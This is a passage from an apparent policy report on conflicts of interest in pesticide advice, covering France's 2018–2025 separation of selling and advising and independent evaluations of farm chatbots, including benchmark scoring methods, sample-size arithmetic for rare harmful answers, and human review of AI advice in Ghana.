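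A made-up example shows how this could lead to too much spraying. Suppose a spray costs $60 a hectare and prevents an outbreak that has a 2% chance of destroying $2,000 worth of crop a hectare. The expected loss without the spray is $40, so a farmer who can absorb an occasional bad year does better on average by not spraying. But the adviser doesn't pay for the spray and could lose her job if there is an outbreak, so she has good reason to recommend spraying.

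The authors call this interpretation tentative because they hadn't predicted which group would show the pattern. Staff advisers may care more about their only employer's crop, and the extra spraying may be worth the money. The authors argue that comparing insects with weeds on the same farms rules out explanations based on the kind of farm that hires staff advisers. But it doesn't rule out all of them, because a farm with unusually bad insect problems has more reason to employ a full-time adviser and would show the same pattern even if nobody feared for their job.

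Holmes and Aghaee (2026), who work at a strawberry research centre in California, are less cautious. They conclude in *PCAs, pesticides and conflicts of interest* that "everyone has an incentive to cover their berries".

If fear of blame does affect advice, removing the commission won't make an adviser neutral. An extension agent who approves a farm chatbot will be blamed if its advice kills a farmer's sesame crop, but if she rejects a good one, probably nobody will ever know. It would therefore be in her interest to reject most of them. Her approval would then be strong evidence that a tool is safe, but few tools would get it, and farmers would lose the benefit of the good ones she rejected. Rosenheim and Culshaw-Maurer suggest that crop insurance might reduce the pressure to overspray, if farmer and adviser agree beforehand to accept a small risk of an outbreak.

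### France separates selling from advice

French law had long tried to limit conflicts of interest among pesticide sellers. Sellers' advisers needed a certificate, and sellers could not tie advisers' pay to the amount of pesticide sold. In 2018 parliament decided that these restrictions weren't enough. According to *Bilan de la séparation des activités de vente et de conseil*, a review by two members of parliament (Potier and Travert, 2023), the Egalim food and farming law of October 2018 authorised the government to separate selling from advising. An ordinance of April 2019 set out the rules, which took effect on 1 January 2021.

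Each business had to choose between selling pesticides and advising on them. A seller could own no more than 10% of an advisory firm, and sellers together no more than 32%. Sellers still had to tell customers about a product's risks and conditions of use, but they could no longer give "specific advice", a written recommendation that names the product, the dose and the field. Farmers who wanted such a recommendation could buy it from an independent adviser.

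The law also required most farms to have a "strategic consultation", in which an independent adviser would examine the whole farm and draw up a plan for using less pesticide. Most farms needed two consultations every five years and small ones needed one, while organic farms and some others were exempt. Without a consultation, farmers could not renew their Certiphyto, the certificate that professional pesticide users must hold.

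A government report had predicted that large cooperatives would probably keep advising and leave sales to buying groups and online platforms. Only two cooperatives did so. Nearly all cooperatives, which account for 60% of the French pesticide market, kept selling, as did nearly all private merchants, which account for the other 40%.

Few farmers went to the independent advisers either. By 22 May 2023, the chambers of agriculture, public bodies that advise farmers, had delivered 9,280 strategic consultations: 398 in 2021, 3,738 in 2022 and 5,144 in the first months of 2023. About 235,000 farms would eventually need one, and those on the normal schedule had until the end of 2023. The chambers were providing slightly more than half of all consultations, so fewer than 8% of these farms could have had one by then.

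A shortage of advisers explains only part of this. Two consultations in five years for every farm would mean 94,000 a year. The chambers had 1,100 qualified advisers in 2021, so to cover them all without outside help, each adviser would have had to do about 85 a year, or fewer than two a week. That is a lot on top of other work, but it doesn't explain why the chambers delivered only 398 in the first year. Potier and Travert also report that farmers had little enthusiasm for the consultations. Each one cost €400–700, and the chambers often gave them to groups, although each was meant to produce a plan for an individual farm.

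Specific advice did no better. The chambers gave it 8,336 times in 2021. It cost €500–1,500 a year, while sellers were still advising their customers for free. They did it orally, and the ministry admitted that its inspectors couldn't catch them without written evidence. If bad oral advice ruined a crop, the seller's insurance wouldn't pay, because legally the advice didn't exist, and the farmer had no document to show a court. Other farmers got no advice at all and relied on the internet or on what they had sprayed the year before.

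Potier and Travert could not isolate the reform's effect because bans on the most toxic substances and changes in the market also affected pesticide use. They thought the reform's effect was small.

### Two explanations for the failure

Sellers and the main farming unions blamed the separation itself. *Mission d'appui sur la réforme du conseil stratégique* (Lobjoit and Zunino, 2024), a report by two agriculture ministry inspectors, describes their argument. They said farmers want help with problems as they come up during the season, from someone they trust who knows the farm, often the cooperative's technician. An outsider who visits for one day every two or three years seems out of touch, they argued. Sellers also complained that the government still expected them to promote ways of using less pesticide but banned them from advising farmers on pesticides, so they couldn't recommend a lower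 dose combined with a biological product.

Independent advisers thought the idea was sound but the reform had never had a fair trial. Their association, the PCIA, complained that people too often presented the consultation as an obligation instead of a chance to change how a farm works, so farmers looked for the cheapest one available. It firmly opposed letting sellers give specific advice again. As a compromise, it proposed letting sellers own a separate company for recommendations, provided the company's only income was the fees it charged for them.

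There is good evidence for part of each account. Potier and Travert thought so few farmers paid for specific advice mainly because sellers kept giving it informally, which supports the independents. But the ministry knew about this and couldn't stop it, which supports the sellers' argument that the rule didn't fit how farmers and cooperatives deal with each other. Lobjoit and Zunino didn't survey farmers, so the claim that farmers trust their cooperative's technician comes mainly from organisations they interviewed, several of which wanted the right to advise again.

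Money probably mattered as much as trust. Before the reform, the price of the pesticide covered the seller's advice. Potier and Travert found no sign that pesticide prices fell afterwards, so a farmer who hired an independent adviser paid the fee on top of the same pesticide bill. France's reform left farmers to pay for advice, whereas an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat changed who paid the auditor.

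The French case is weak evidence on whether sellers' advice is biased, because most sellers never stopped giving it. It is better evidence on the capacity of independent advice and whether farmers use it. Separating advice from sales works only if farmers then go to independent advisers, and most French farmers kept relying on sellers.

### Sellers can advise again

The government retreated in stages. In December 2023 it offered a provisional one-year certificate to farmers who had booked a consultation. In February 2024, in response to farmers' protests, the prime minister promised to abolish the consultation in its existing form. In April the government extended certificates by another year, and the minister gave Lobjoit and Zunino two months to help design a replacement.

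In their June 2024 report, they proposed making the consultation voluntary and covering pesticide reduction more fully in the certificate training. They were willing to let sellers advise again, with safeguards. Companies with more than ten employees would have to keep selling and advising in different departments, with separate staff, managers, targets and invoices. Advisers would have to put their advice in writing. Certifiers would visit companies as well as check their paperwork, and a company that broke the rules could lose its licence.

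Deputies in the Assemblée nationale were divided. In a committee debate, Patrice Martin argued that strictly separating sales from advice had weakened farmers' economic independence and made useful technical advice harder to get. Supporters of an amendment wanted to ensure that nobody could both sell pesticides and advise farmers on how to use less of them.

A new law in August 2025, *Loi n° 2025-794 du 11/08/25 visant à lever les contraintes* (2025), lets distributors advise again. Manufacturers still can't, unless they make only certain lower-risk products, such as biological controls. The law defines advice as any individual recommendation to use a pesticide. Advisers must put it in writing, invoice for it separately and favour alternatives to pesticides. The law also makes the strategic consultation optional.

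France let companies both sell pesticides and give advice well before it had safeguards against conflicts of interest. In December 2025, the *Arrêté portant modification des arrêtés du 16 octobre 2020* (2025) removed the separation requirements from the standards that certifiers apply. That month DRAAF Grand Est (2025), a regional office of the agriculture ministry, told companies that they could apply immediately for licences both to sell pesticides and to give strategic advice. The office expected the rules on conflicts of interest in the first half of 2026.

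A draft of those rules, the Ministère de l'agriculture's *Décret relatif à la prévention des conflits d'intérêts*, went to public consultation in June 2026. It applies to people who give strategic advice inside a company that also sells pesticides. They must have a relevant qualification or five years' experience, and keep their training up to date. They can't do sales work, and their pay can't depend on pesticide sales. The draft exempts small companies from the ban on doing both jobs.

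Eight of the 37 responses called the safeguards too weak, according to the summary in the Ministère de l'agriculture's *Participation du public* (2026). Three responses, for example, warned that sellers could use their sales income to subsidise advice and undercut independent advisers. In its reasons for the decision, published under the same title, the Ministère de l'agriculture (2026) answered that the rules exist to keep advice objective, and that protecting competition is a separate matter. It refused to require a stricter separation, because the 2025 law had just removed one, but it narrowed the exemption to companies that can't assign a full-time person to advice.

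The draft decree's rules on conflicts of interest cover only the optional long-term plan. They leave out the advice farmers ask for most often, such as what to spray this week, where a seller's interest is probably strongest. For this everyday advice, the law relies mainly on the written record and the separate invoice. That would at least give inspectors something to check, provided sellers write their advice down, which they avoided doing when it was illegal for them to give it.

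### Suppliers that offer AI advice

Lobjoit and Zunino hoped that decision-support software could partly make up for the shortage of advisers. Some companies that develop this software also make pesticides. The inspectors mention xarvio Healthy Fields, which belongs to the German chemical company BASF. Bayer and Syngenta, which sell seed and pesticides, have their own digital farming platforms, FieldView and Cropwise. Suppliers also hold seats in a consortium that is building a benchmark for farm chatbots.

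Healthy Fields changes what the supplier earns money from. As Lobjoit and Zunino describe it, the supplier guarantees the farmer a result and combines several methods to achieve it with less pesticide. A supplier that earns the same however much the farmer sprays has less reason to recommend extra treatments. But if it has to pay whenever disease gets through, it has a reason to spray just in case, much like an adviser who fears for her job. It can also still choose its own brands. The scheme ran into a legal problem in France, where officials thought a farmer spraying under it would be working as a contractor and would need a licence.

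The Swiss, Danish and Californian studies examined advice from people and companies, not from AI tools. Their closest evidence on whether suppliers favour their own products comes from California, where adjuvants were the only product that sales advisers' clients used more often. Several large distributors make their own adjuvants and earn more on them than on pesticides. The effect was small, but it suggests that a supplier's AI tool might steer farmers towards certain brands and extras without increasing the total amount they spray. A study that measured only total pesticide use could miss this.

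Unlike a human sales adviser, a chatbot has no reputation in the district that one bad season could ruin. But software is much easier to test than the advice a technician gives a farmer in a field.

Suppose independent trials rate ten fungicides as equally good against a disease, and the company behind the tool makes three of them. If the tool chose among the ten at random, it would recommend the company's products about 60 times in 200 independent test cases, and the chance of 80 or more would be well below 1%. Farmers would want to know about a count that high, though it wouldn't prove that the company had biased the tool on purpose, because the tool may have been trained on more information about its owner's products than about other companies'.

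French law would treat these tools differently depending on who owns them. Article 1 of the 2025 law doesn't mention software, but its definition of advice covers any individual recommendation to use a pesticide. Read literally, the article would stop a pesticide manufacturer's chatbot from telling a farmer what to spray on her field. A cooperative that sells the same manufacturer's products could offer an identical chatbot if it had a licence to advise and sent a separate invoice.

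## Extension scientists and a university consortium test farm chatbots

Universities and extension services have started to test the chatbots that farmers use, and by early 2026 three groups in the United States had graded chatbots' answers to farming questions. Four weed scientists gave the best chatbot a score of 60%. Two educators at Penn State Extension found that some chatbots did fairly well and others gave potentially harmful answers. A consortium led by the University of Illinois gave several chatbots scores above 95%.

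These results look contradictory, but the groups asked different kinds of questions and marked the answers in different ways.

### Weed scientists mark four chatbots

In *Battle of the Bots*, an article from the US weed research network GROW, four extension scientists put 24 questions to ChatGPT, Google Gemini, DeepSeek and ExtensionBot. The Extension Foundation, a nonprofit that supports university extension services, runs ExtensionBot. The bot uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model looks up passages in a chosen set of documents, here mainly extension publications, before it answers.

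The scientists wrote questions like the ones farmers ask extension staff every week, including some with several steps and a few with misspellings. They rated each answer excellent (3 points), good (2), fair (1) or poor (0). ChatGPT earned 60% of the available points and ExtensionBot 54%, while the other two chatbots earned 56% and 51%.

GROW likens 60% to a D minus, but a chatbot that gave a good answer to every question would score only 67% on this scale. ChatGPT averaged 1.8 points per question, slightly below good. The best and worst chatbots were about six points apart out of 72, so a different set of 24 questions could easily have changed the ranking.

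The chatbots did much worse on questions about herbicide labels. ExtensionBot scored 43% and the others between 19% and 33%. These percentages would be consistent with seven questions worth 21 points in total, with nine points for the best chatbot and four for the worst. The answers were usually true but left out things a farmer needs to know. When the testers asked whether clethodim, a herbicide that kills grasses, can be used in alfalfa, all four chatbots correctly said yes but left out cautions, such as that some grasses survive it or that mixing it with certain other products can weaken it. None of them told the farmer to read the label. Michael Flessner, one of the testers, suspects that old labels still circulating online caused some of the errors, although the only label that counts is "the one on the jug".

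Some answers were wrong. John Wallace of Penn State asked DeepSeek whether metribuzin would control pigweeds that resist atrazine. DeepSeek confidently said yes, claiming that metribuzin works in a different way. Both herbicides attack the same process in the plant, so a weed that survives one may survive the other. DeepSeek gave no source, so a farmer would have had little reason to doubt it. GROW found that only ExtensionBot consistently linked to its sources.

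The article has no date and doesn't name the model versions. The Extension Foundation's *Independent evaluation*, a page promoting the foundation's products, dates it to March 2026. Vendors have released newer models since then, so the scores are out of date. The scores were unstable even at the time, because the chatbots often gave a different answer when the testers repeated a question.

### Ten questions about cucumbers

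Leah Fronk and Jim Ladlee of Penn State Extension asked eight chatbots ten questions about growing cucumbers, covering disease, pesticides, nutrients and general production. Fronk compared the answers with what she would recommend, based on Penn State's research and production guides, and rated them for accuracy and usefulness.

Grok 3 and the free version of Gemini did relatively well. According to Vegetable Growers News' *AI takes root* (2026), the free versions of Copilot and ChatGPT ranked lower, and paid tools generally beat free ones. Even the best tools had "significant limitations". Fronk and Ladlee concluded that growers shouldn't fully trust the chatbots to choose pesticides or set application rates.

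Fronk calls the analysis informal, and because she was the only rater, we can't tell how far another agronomist would have agreed with her. That probably matters more for some answers than others. *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory* (Singh, Ganesh and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar exercise at Digital Green, a nonprofit that runs a chatbot for small farmers. Reviewers there agreed more than 90% of the time about doses and application rates, but less often about timing or whether to use organic or chemical methods. On the other hand, Fronk judged the answers by what works in Pennsylvania, which is what a grower there needs to know.

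Fronk and Ladlee recommend chatbots for identifying pests and diseases from photos. But AIFARMS (2025), an agricultural AI institute at the University of Illinois, reports that even leading models could not reliably answer farming questions that came with images. Its researchers built the test from 110,000 real conversations between the public and extension experts.

### AI AgriBench

The same university produced a much larger test of text answers. Its Center for Digital Agriculture announced a consortium in March 2025 and released version 0.5 of a benchmark, AI AgriBench, in January 2026. The center's *Building Trust in AI Agronomy Through Transparent Benchmarking* describes the benchmark as a test of core agronomic knowledge across 31 crops.

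The center started with more than 400,000 documents, mostly from university extension services. It used GPT-4o mini, a small language model, to write questions that a farmer might ask based on passages from these documents, each with an answer of two to four paragraphs. This produced 84,385 question-and-answer pairs. Software removed duplicates, questions that were too technical for farmers, and answers that the source passage didn't support. The center then recruited 31 agronomists to review 951 of the remaining pairs, and 23 of them finished. The final benchmark contains 416 pairs that received only "good" ratings.

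Three other language models score the chatbots' answers. For each question, the judge models receive the agronomists' approved answer, the chatbot's answer and scoring instructions. They score the chatbot from 0 to 100 for accuracy, relevance, completeness and conciseness. The usual judges are Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2. When one of these is being tested, GPT-5.1 replaces it so that no model scores its own answers.

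AI AgriBench reports that several systems scored above 95% for accuracy and more than half scored above 90%, with little difference between topics. The main complaint was that answers were too long. These scores are average marks, not the share of answers that were right. A chatbot could reach 95% by losing a few marks on every question or by giving 396 perfect answers and 20 worthless ones, a difference that matters a great deal to a farmer.

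The models might have done well because the source documents were in their training data. To check this, the center scored several of them separately on 146 questions from documents published after September 2024, when these models' training data ended. Their scores barely changed. This is reassuring, though new bulletins often repeat old advice that a model could have learned elsewhere. AI AgriBench says the question needs more careful experiments.

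### Does searching extension documents help?

The test also compared models that search extension documents with the same models answering without them. Searching the documents made no significant difference to accuracy for either ExtensionBot or CropWizard, the University of Illinois's own farm chatbot.

The Extension Foundation (2025) had publicised a more favourable finding, quoting a report from the Council for Agricultural Science and Technology that rated ExtensionBot's answers as more accurate and consistent than those of general AI models.

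CropWizard should have had an advantage in AI AgriBench, because it searches the same collection that the questions came from. But a model that already scores 95% can gain at most five points by looking things up. The center's instructions for writing the questions also ruled out references to particular regions, which reduced the need to look things up, since extension documents ought to help most with local advice.

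In a study that the Extension Foundation cites, researchers in Texas and Oklahoma asked three OpenAI models whether five acres is enough land for a cow and her calf. They asked each model 1,000 times about a dry county in Texas and a wetter one in Florida, where the right answers differ. Accuracy ranged from 0.2% to 99.8%, depending on the model. ExtensionBot answered correctly for the region its documents covered and didn't guess about the other. The study appeared in January 2025, so the models were already old when AI AgriBench came out, but the question is closer to what a rancher would ask.

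RAG also lets a chatbot show where an answer came from, which the weed scientists valued but AI AgriBench didn't score. So the benchmark is good evidence that strong models don't need extension documents to answer general agronomy questions, but it doesn't show whether those documents help with pests in a grower's county.

### Why the scores are so far apart

Newer models may explain some of the gap between 60% and 95%. AI AgriBench included models from late 2025, such as GPT-5.1, while GROW may have used older ones. But ExtensionBot was included in both tests. The weed scientists gave it 54%, while in AI AgriBench, according to the Extension Foundation, it came sixth out of 27 chatbots, which probably means it scored above 90% for accuracy. The foundation can swap the model underneath ExtensionBot and may have done so between the tests, but that seems unlikely to explain most of such a large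 difference.

The marking scales probably account for more. An answer that a weed scientist called good earned 67% of the points, but a judge model marking the same answer out of 100 might well give it 90. The two percentages therefore measure different things, and readers can't compare them directly.

The questions also differed. Reading herbicide labels lowered GROW's scores, but AI AgriBench drew its questions from extension bulletins and research papers, not labels. It also left out the choice of seed and other products, and decisions that depend on a farm's own soil tests, field history or weather, although farmers commonly ask for advice on these. The center dropped questions that were too technical and question-answer pairs that reviewers disagreed about. Dropping them gives the judges a clear answer to mark against, but probably removes many of the questions that chatbots get wrong.

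A scientist who knows a herbicide can notice that a chatbot failed to mention a restriction, even if the restriction isn't in the answer key. A judge model mainly checks whether the chatbot's answer agrees with the approved one. If the approved answer leaves out a caution, the judge may not mark the chatbot down for omitting it too. AI AgriBench doesn't report how closely the judges' marks match those that agronomists would give.

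Digital Green's method is stricter. Singh and colleagues broke expert answers for farmers in Bihar, India, into single facts, such as applying 60 kg of urea per hectare 21 days after transplanting rice, and counted how many of these facts a chatbot's answer contained. GPT-4o mini gave only 26% of them, and about 50% after extra training on expert-checked facts. The advice to "apply fertilizer appropriately" isn't false and might earn some credit from a judge rating the whole answer, but it contains none of the facts the farmer needs. The researchers also checked separately for statements that contradict the experts, so that a good average score wouldn't hide a dangerous dose.

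Nobody has yet given the same answers to both sets of markers. The weed scientists could mark a sample of the answers from AI AgriBench, or the judge models could mark the answers to GROW's 24 questions. Either would take little work and show how much of the gap comes from the marking.

AI AgriBench plans to add photos, farm-specific decisions and possibly a measure of safety. The Center for Digital Agriculture's home page promotes the benchmark but doesn't mention a newer version. Researchers elsewhere have begun to test whole decisions. *Can AI Improve Farm Decision Making?* (Walters, June 2026) reports a University of Nebraska study in which ChatGPT made farm management decisions. Its yields were above average, but profit still depended on human expertise, which a test of agronomy knowledge alone could not have shown.

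### How many good answers are enough?

None of these tests could rule out rare mistakes like the one that killed Wu's sesame. Suppose a chatbot gives harmful answers at a rate *p*, and a tester picks questions at random from those that farmers ask. The chance of getting *n* harmless answers in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If this chance is below 5%, a clean run is good evidence that the true rate is lower than *p*. The highest rate that a clean run leaves plausible is therefore

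*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*),

which is close to 3/*n* when *n* is large.

| Answers, all harmless | Highest plausible rate of harmful answers |
|---|---|
| 10 (as many as Penn State asked) | 26% |
| 24 (as many as GROW asked) | 12% |
| 416 (as many as AI AgriBench asks) | 0.7% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

These figures assume that the chatbot gives no harmful answers in the test. If it gave one, the tester would need about 4,700 answers instead of 3,000 to show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. Fronk asked each chatbot ten questions and found some potentially harmful answers, and AI AgriBench doesn't count harmful answers separately.

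Whether 0.7% is acceptable depends on how many people use the chatbot and how bad the harm is. Digital Green's chatbot has answered more than 1.5 million questions in four countries. About 10,500 of those answers would have been harmful at a rate of 0.7%, and about 1,500 at 0.1%.

Marking 3,000 answers at five minutes each would take an agronomist 250 hours, or about six weeks of full-time work. Doing this for 27 chatbots would take one person more than three years, and vendors would have replaced most of the models by then. This is the best argument for using judge models. But if a judge misses some harmful answers, a result of zero is less convincing. If the judges caught 70% of harmful answers, finding none in 416 would rule out only harmful-answer rates above about 1%.

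The calculation also assumes that the test questions resemble the ones farmers ask. If a chatbot's advice is dangerous only for sesame, 3,000 questions about maize won't reveal it. An extension agent can do better by asking about topics where mistakes are likely, such as herbicides for minor crops. If 5% of answers to such questions were harmful, 59 questions would give her a 95% chance of catching at least one. She would learn little about how often the chatbot fails overall, but she might find a mistake that would ruin a farmer's crop.

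### Extension services with chatbots of their own

After describing the weaknesses of the eight chatbots, Penn State Extension's article recommends Tilva, an AI assistant the extension service launched in January 2026. Tilva answers from the service's own publications and other approved sources, and takes local weather and soil into account. Penn State Extension calls it a pilot and says educators test it, especially on high-risk topics. Tilva also refers users to a human expert when the stakes are high.

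These are sensible precautions, but the article gives no score for Tilva on the ten cucumber questions. Fronk, who rated the other chatbots, also helps review Tilva's answers, though there is no sign that she marked the others unfairly. A grower who reads that general chatbots can be harmful and that Tilva uses trusted sources will probably conclude, without evidence, that Tilva did better. Vegetable Growers News also lists Tilva and CropWizard as places to find trusted answers, without test results for either. Penn State could fix this by having an agronomist from another university mark Tilva's answers alongside the rest, without knowing which chatbot wrote them.

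The Extension Foundation has more at stake because it both runs a chatbot and sells access to the technology behind it. According to the foundation's *ExtensionBot*, the chatbot runs on a federal grant of at most $180,000 a year and handled over 60,000 conversations in the year to April 2025. Each conversation therefore cost at most about $3, which is very cheap for extension advice. The foundation's *About RootSource* calls RootSource "a commercial product" and offers it to companies that want to add farm advice to their own software.

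The foundation promotes RootSource with an "Independent evaluation" page that cites both GROW and AI AgriBench. The page includes ExtensionBot's 80% score on herbicide resistance, the best of the four chatbots in GROW's evaluation, but omits its scores of 54% overall and 43% on labels. It also includes ExtensionBot's high rank in AI AgriBench but omits the finding that RAG made no significant difference. The foundation assures buyers that nobody tailored the questions to ExtensionBot. That may be true, but the questions came from extension publications, which ExtensionBot also searches.

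The foundation discloses on the same page that it is a founding member of the consortium behind AI AgriBench, and it acknowledges that the benchmark didn't measure how often chatbots make things up. Yet the Extension Foundation's *Extension AI* presents ExtensionBot as avoiding general AI's high risk of invented answers, the claim a buyer would most want someone else to check.

Most farmers know that a pesticide seller has an interest in its products, though researchers disagree about how much this affects the seller's advice. Farmers more easily overlook an extension service's interest in its own chatbot because they think of extension as neutral. The weed scientists show that extension staff can be critical of an extension product, since they praised ExtensionBot for its sources but ranked it third out of four.

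### Companies in the consortium

AI AgriBench's members also have products to promote. Its founding members include Bayer, John Deere, Microsoft, the Extension Foundation and KissanAI, a small company that makes farm chatbots. Digital Green and several other providers of farm advice joined later. Membership fees pay for part of the work. A federally funded research institute and the Center for Digital Agriculture pay for the rest.

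The university has an interest too. CropWizard's *Benchmarking Research and AI AgriBench* names Vikram Adve as head of both CropWizard and the consortium, so he oversees a test of his own chatbot. The published results are some evidence against bias, since they report that CropWizard's document search didn't significantly improve accuracy.

In Illinois Extension's radio interview *Transforming Farming Through AI* (2025), Adve and Tami Craig Schilling, a retired Bayer vice president who sits on the steering committee, explained why companies are involved. Bayer had built its own chatbot for about 5,000 employees and hoped to offer it to farmers eventually. Schilling wanted an "honest third party broker" to run a common test, so that every company would feel the same pressure to give correct answers. Start-ups often can't afford much testing, and sharing the work makes it cheaper. Adve added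 that small companies are keen to join because they think they can beat the large ones.

Schilling also hoped that the industry could regulate itself and so avoid different rules in every country. This gives members a reason to want results that reassure governments. A first benchmark on which most systems score above 90% might reassure them, whatever its designers intended. But AI AgriBench acknowledges that the test is now too easy for the best systems, and warns that it doesn't cover on-farm decisions.

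The consortium has several safeguards. It has so far used only public documents, so no company supplies the material behind the questions. It publishes its method and code, uses the same judges and instructions for every entrant, and keeps the approved answers secret. The Center for Digital Agriculture also promised an independent oversight board in *U. of I. Center for Digital Ag Announces New Generative AI Benchmarking* (2025). AI AgriBench's published list of the people involved includes a steering committee, with members from Digital Green and formerly from Bayer, but no oversight board.

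The way companies enter is a bigger weakness. They fill in a form, download the questions, run their own system and email the answers back, whereas in a variety trial the university grows the seed and weighs the harvest itself. The university can't easily tell whether the answers came from the product that farmers use, or whether an agronomist improved them first. A vendor could also adjust its product to do well on these 416 questions, as one maker of medical-records software did to pass a certification test. The center says it keeps the questions and answers confidential to prevent this, but every entrant gets the questions, and the answers are in public documents.

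There is no evidence that any company has cheated. The university could make cheating much harder by putting new questions to each product through an ordinary user's account. That would cost more, and companies would have to give the university access to tools that aren't public. Entry is also voluntary for private services, so a company whose chatbot does badly can stay off the list. Companies with public chatbots such as ChatGPT don't have this choice, because the university can test those itself.

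The conflict of interest will become more serious if AI AgriBench adds questions about product choice, as it plans to. Bayer helps run the benchmark, which hardly matters for questions about soil nitrogen, but if the question is which fungicide to buy, someone has to decide whether the approved answer names a Bayer product. Adve expects that the consortium will sometimes need companies' own data and will have to find a way to keep the comparison statistically fair. Independent field trials would be a better basis for the answers than data from the companies that sell the products.

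### Testing more than the answers

Even a perfect set of test questions would show only whether a chatbot can give good advice. In their CGIAR article, Kpodo and three co-authors describe a proposal to evaluate farm chatbots at three levels. Tests of the model cover its knowledge and reasoning. Tests of the system cover whether farmers can use the tool and find it relevant. A review of the process covers who is responsible, how they handle risks and where human experts step in.

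GROW, Penn State and AI AgriBench mostly tested models. AI AgriBench also tested complete advisory services, but it scored only the text they produced. The people typing in the questions weren't farmers, so the test left out the incomplete first questions that field officers hear from farmers. Adve's group has also built MIRAGE, a benchmark that tests whether a model requests more information when needed before it answers.

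Precision Development, a nonprofit that advises small farmers and a member of the AI AgriBench consortium, also watches how people use its tools. In one of its apps, many users couldn't find the buttons for temperature, prices and language because they tapped the words instead of the icons next to them. A farmer who can't find the language button may never read the advice, however well the chatbot scores. An extension agent with no knowledge of AI could spot this problem by watching a few farmers use the app.

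## Extension officers who check AI answers before farmers see them

A benchmark measures a chatbot's overall performance and can miss a rare dangerous answer. An extension officer can instead approve each answer before the farmer sees it, which engineers call having a human in the loop. The officer has to judge only whether the answer suits the farmer's crop, not how often the chatbot is wrong. The check also still works after a vendor changes the model. But every question takes up an officer's time, and the check helps only if the officer notices the mistakes.

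### From the farmer's photo to the officer's approval

Researchers at the universities of Sheffield and Ghana and a British company, Mutus Tech, built a pest-advice app called Pezego and piloted it with government extension officers in two regions of Ghana. According to *Pezego-HITL* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), the farmer photographs the damage, and the app names the pest and passes on the crop, its growth stage and the location.

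The software first looks for an earlier answer that an officer has already approved. The crop, pest and growth stage must all match. It then calculates a similarity score,

*s* = 0.6 × (match of location) + 0.4 × (similarity of the damage descriptions),

and reuses the earlier answer if *s* is at least 0.83. When two reports come from the same place, the location match is 1, so the descriptions need a similarity of only 0.575. The score leaves out the weather, although a newly drafted answer takes it into account.

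If no earlier answer is close enough, a language model searches a database of registered pesticides and drafts advice from what it finds. A second step checks the draft against rules, such as whether the product is registered in Ghana and whether the dose is safe at that growth stage, and sends it back for rewriting if it breaks one. Li and colleagues ran 1,240 simulated queries and had another language model judge the results. The full system followed every rule in 94% of its answers, compared with 62% for a language model alone, but about one in 17 of the full system's answers still broke a rule.

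The draft then goes to an officer in the farmer's area, who marks it as verified or edits it. The farmer gets a notification that an officer has checked the report, with a button to call the officer. The system adds the approved version to its stored answers for reuse.

It isn't clear whether officers recheck stored answers when the system reuses them. Li and colleagues write that officers validate all drafts, but also that the system serves stored answers immediately. In the simulation, 60% of queries got a stored answer. If officers don't recheck these, one mistaken approval can send the same wrong answer to hundreds of farmers.

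### What the officers and farmers reported

At training workshops, officers reviewed 135 of Pezego's drafts. They approved 102 unchanged, edited 14 without altering the agronomic advice, and made substantive changes to 19. Sixteen of the 19 involved the choice or dose of pesticide, where officers added local brand names or exact dilution rates. Nine involved safety, such as protective clothing.

Li and colleagues count the other 116 drafts, or 86%, as correct because the officers accepted them, so a wrong draft that an officer approved would count as a success. If the 19 drafts the officers changed were 70% of the flawed ones, there would be about 27 flawed drafts, and the officers would have approved eight of them.

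All 30 officers in the pilot also answered a questionnaire. Twenty-five agreed that it was important to be able to edit the AI's plan, and 14 agreed that they had noticed it making mistakes. Li and colleagues present the second result as mistakes in nearly half of the cases, but officers reported only whether they had noticed any.

Of the 36 farmers surveyed, 34 agreed that knowing an officer had checked a report made them trust the advice more, and nobody disagreed. Most also said the app had saved most of their crops, but these were their own estimates. Nobody measured harvests or compared these farmers with others who didn't have the app. The survey had no group that received unchecked answers, so it can't show that the officer's check changed what farmers did or made the advice safer. Still, 24 of the 36 had previously bought sprays from a local shop without any advice, and for them even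 imperfectly checked advice may be an improvement.

### Services with no approval step

Digital Green's chatbot, Farmer.Chat, sends its answers straight to the user. Singh, Wang'ombe and colleagues (2024) report in *Farmer.Chat* that the chatbot gained 8,805 users in Kenya in about a year. Some were farmers, and others were government extension agents or lead farmers who each pass advice on to 15–30 neighbours. A farmer might therefore hear the chatbot's advice from someone who had never checked it.

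Agents and lead farmers often checked advice by trying it on their own land before they shared it. That works well for a new planting method, but it is too slow for a pest outbreak. The agents also said that farmers often asked about things outside the agents' expertise. An agent who asks a chatbot because she doesn't know the answer will struggle to recognize a wrong one. An officer reviewing drafts in Pezego would have the same difficulty with questions she couldn't answer herself.

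One lead farmer told the researchers that "the answers are 100% correct". When software compared the chatbot's answers with its source documents, nearly 80% scored high for factual accuracy and the rest scored medium or low. The chatbot's models are long out of date, but people who pass on advice may overrate newer ones too.

Farmer.Chat has since grown to more than a million users, by Digital Green's count (Rural 21, *Testing AI advisory services*). High, Singh and Nemes (*Artificial Intelligence for Agricultural Extension*, 2025) find that Farmer.Chat still leans towards one-way advice to individuals, and argue that it needs trusted local networks to reach its potential.

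The Agricultural Information Exchange Platform (AIEP), a project funded by the Gates Foundation, built five services in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar that also answer farmers directly. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) describes a bean grower who phones one of these services and asks in Swahili when to plant. Software transcribes her question, translates it into English, looks up planting advice and the weather forecast, drafts an answer and reads it back in Swahili five to eight seconds later. If an officer had to check each answer first, farmers would wait longer. The officer would also need to hear the original recording, because some errors happen before the model drafts anything. In Hindi, the software sometimes turned "mushroom" into "mosquitoes", so an officer who saw only the English text might approve an answer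 about mosquitoes for a farmer who had asked about mushrooms.

The survey firm 60 Decibels interviewed more than 800 users of these services and asked how likely they were to recommend the service, on a scale from 0 to 10. The share answering 9 or 10 minus the share answering 6 or less averaged 60 points, compared with 26 for other digital farm services in Kenya and 40 in Bihar. A third of users didn't find the information easy to understand, although 30% had a degree or similar qualification, far more than among small farmers generally. Half of those who hadn't acted on the advice said they couldn't get or afford what it required. Nobody measured yields here either. These farmers were happy with answers that no officer had checked, so the high ratings in Ghana are little evidence of what the checking added.

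### A hundred hours a week

Suppose an officer serves 1,000 farmers, each farmer asks two questions a week, and each check takes three minutes. Checking all 2,000 answers would take 100 hours a week, or two and a half full-time jobs. The officers in the Ghanaian pilot supported 1,481 farmers on average, which would mean 148 hours a week at the same rates.

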